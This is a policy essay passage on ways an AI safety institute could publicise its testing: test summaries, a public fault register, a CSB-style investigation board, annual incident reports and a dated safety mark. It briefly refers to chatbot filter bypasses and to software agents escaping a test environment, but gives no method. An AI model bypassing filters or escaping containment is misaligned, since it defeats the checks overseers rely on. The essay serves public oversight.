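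Each summary should state how many testers worked on the model, how long they had it and which dangers they did not look into. Readers could then see if a government kept its institute open but cut the testing, a kind of change that customers can't see from a bank's sign. Buell and colleagues' research on showing residents the city's repair work gives some reason to think that people value evidence of effort. A hospital's purchasing manager could put the summary to more practical use by insisting on a recent one before signing a contract.

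A register would do most to show that testing prevents something. Each entry could give the date, the type of fault, and how often an attack succeeded before and after the developer's repair. A useful precedent is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a public catalogue of software flaws that the American government pays for. Most people have never heard of it, but security staff around the world use its numbering to be sure they mean the same flaw. In April 2025 the contract to run it came within a day of expiring. Security specialists protested, and the government almost immediately extended the contract by 11 months.

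That list records flaws in products that people already use, whereas an AI register would include faults that developers had fixed before release, which fewer outsiders would need to know about to do their jobs. A register would attract more defenders if it also covered faults in released models, such as a way to bypass a chatbot's filters, because companies that build products on those models would have to check it regularly.

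The number of entries would be a poor measure of success, because an institute could split one fault into five entries and a developer could argue that a serious fault was trivial. Outside reviewers would need the original evidence, especially for entries that the developer disputed. Entries on open models would have to leave out more detail.

Public investigations would cost more. An AI investigation board the size of the CSB would cost about $14 million a year, more than the $10 million that Congress allocates to CAISI. It would also need powers like the CSB's to demand documents and question witnesses. The investigators who studied OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack had neither power and accepted limits that the company set. The law also keeps the CSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, as it does for air crash investigations.

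An AI board could copy the CSB's films almost directly. Few people would read a long technical report on how software agents escaped from a test environment, but an eight-minute animation could show each step and where a simple precaution would have stopped them. The board would have to leave out any step that an attacker could still use. Public hearings would give journalists a scheduled event to attend and let people from the affected organisation ask questions. But a board that investigates only after something goes wrong would not show the public any of the testing that had worked.

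An independent board might be vulnerable to legal challenge in the United States. The White House already calls the CSB's independence unconstitutional, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have reduced federal agencies' independence. Partly for that reason, the federation wants private auditors to do the testing under government supervision. An investigation board inside an ordinary department would avoid the constitutional objection but would give ministers or a president more say over what it published.

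An annual incident report costs the least, and officials in California and New York already have to write one. To get attention, it should come out when people can use it. The consumer group U.S. PIRG has published a report on dangerous toys every autumn for decades, just before parents start their Christmas shopping. An AI report could come out before the school year starts, for example, with a chapter on chatbots that children use. The chapter on attacks by AI agents would probably get less coverage, but it would be in a report that some parents had opened.

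The report would also need more than totals, such as how many companies had filed nothing, how long developers took to report, and how many warnings officials passed on to other firms. The last figure is the closest incident reporting comes to showing a benefit.

### What a mark can honestly promise

A mark would be the most visible of these designs and the easiest to misunderstand. In 2024 a financial middleman called Synapse went bankrupt, and more than 100,000 customers of the apps that used it lost access to their money. Many had read that the FDIC insured their deposits, but that insurance pays out only when a bank fails, and none had. People who saw a government mark on a chatbot could easily make the same mistake and assume that a chatbot tested for hacking ability also gave sound medical advice.

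Officials could limit the mark to a dated statement, such as "AISI tested this version for cyberattack risks in March". Even that would become misleading if the developer changed the model in April. Energy Star products mostly stay as the manufacturer built them, whereas a developer can update a chatbot every few weeks. AISI would have to retest after every large change or withdraw the mark, and a government that cut AISI's staff would probably be tempted to let old marks stand.

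A label awarded without proper checks can also mislead people more than no label. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sought Energy Star certification for 20 invented products and obtained it for 15, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol. Officials had sometimes relied on the manufacturer's word when awarding a logo that shoppers trusted. The EPA then required independent laboratories to test products before certification. A label for AI safeguards that relied on the developer's own results would have the same weakness.

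Companies would certainly use the safety mark in advertising, which would help protect it. Manufacturers defended Energy Star because it helped them sell things. But if nearly every AI model earned the mark, it would not help buyers choose, and if only one or two did, most developers would lobby against it. The EPA deals with this by raising Energy Star's standards as more products meet them. That approach suits energy use better than safety, because a fridge that misses the new standard is still safe to sell, while a model that fails a basic hacking test perhaps should not be on the market.

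The larger problem is that users would gain little from choosing a model with the mark. An efficient fridge lowers the buyer's own electricity bill, and a five-star car protects the people inside it. But if a chatbot could help a criminal attack a hospital, a student is no safer for doing homework with a different one. A consumer mark would make more sense for dangers to the user, such as harmful advice to children. Purchasing rules like the hospital's would create stronger demand for tests of hacking ability.

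Publicity can also make testers timid. If a bad result could cut a company's value by billions, officials would prefer tests they could defend against its lawyers, with standard questions and clear pass marks. Such tests are fair and repeatable, but developers can prepare for them, as carmakers did for the driver's-side crash test. Testers often find unexpected faults by improvising, but improvised tests are harder to defend as a fair comparison between companies.

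An institute could separate scoring models from looking for unexpected flaws. It would base any score on standard tests and publish the results on a fixed date. Its staff would also spend part of their time trying whatever they thought might break the model, and would add what they found to the register only after the developer had had time to respond. The developer could then fix an unexpected flaw without lowering its score, and testers would have less reason to avoid looking for one.
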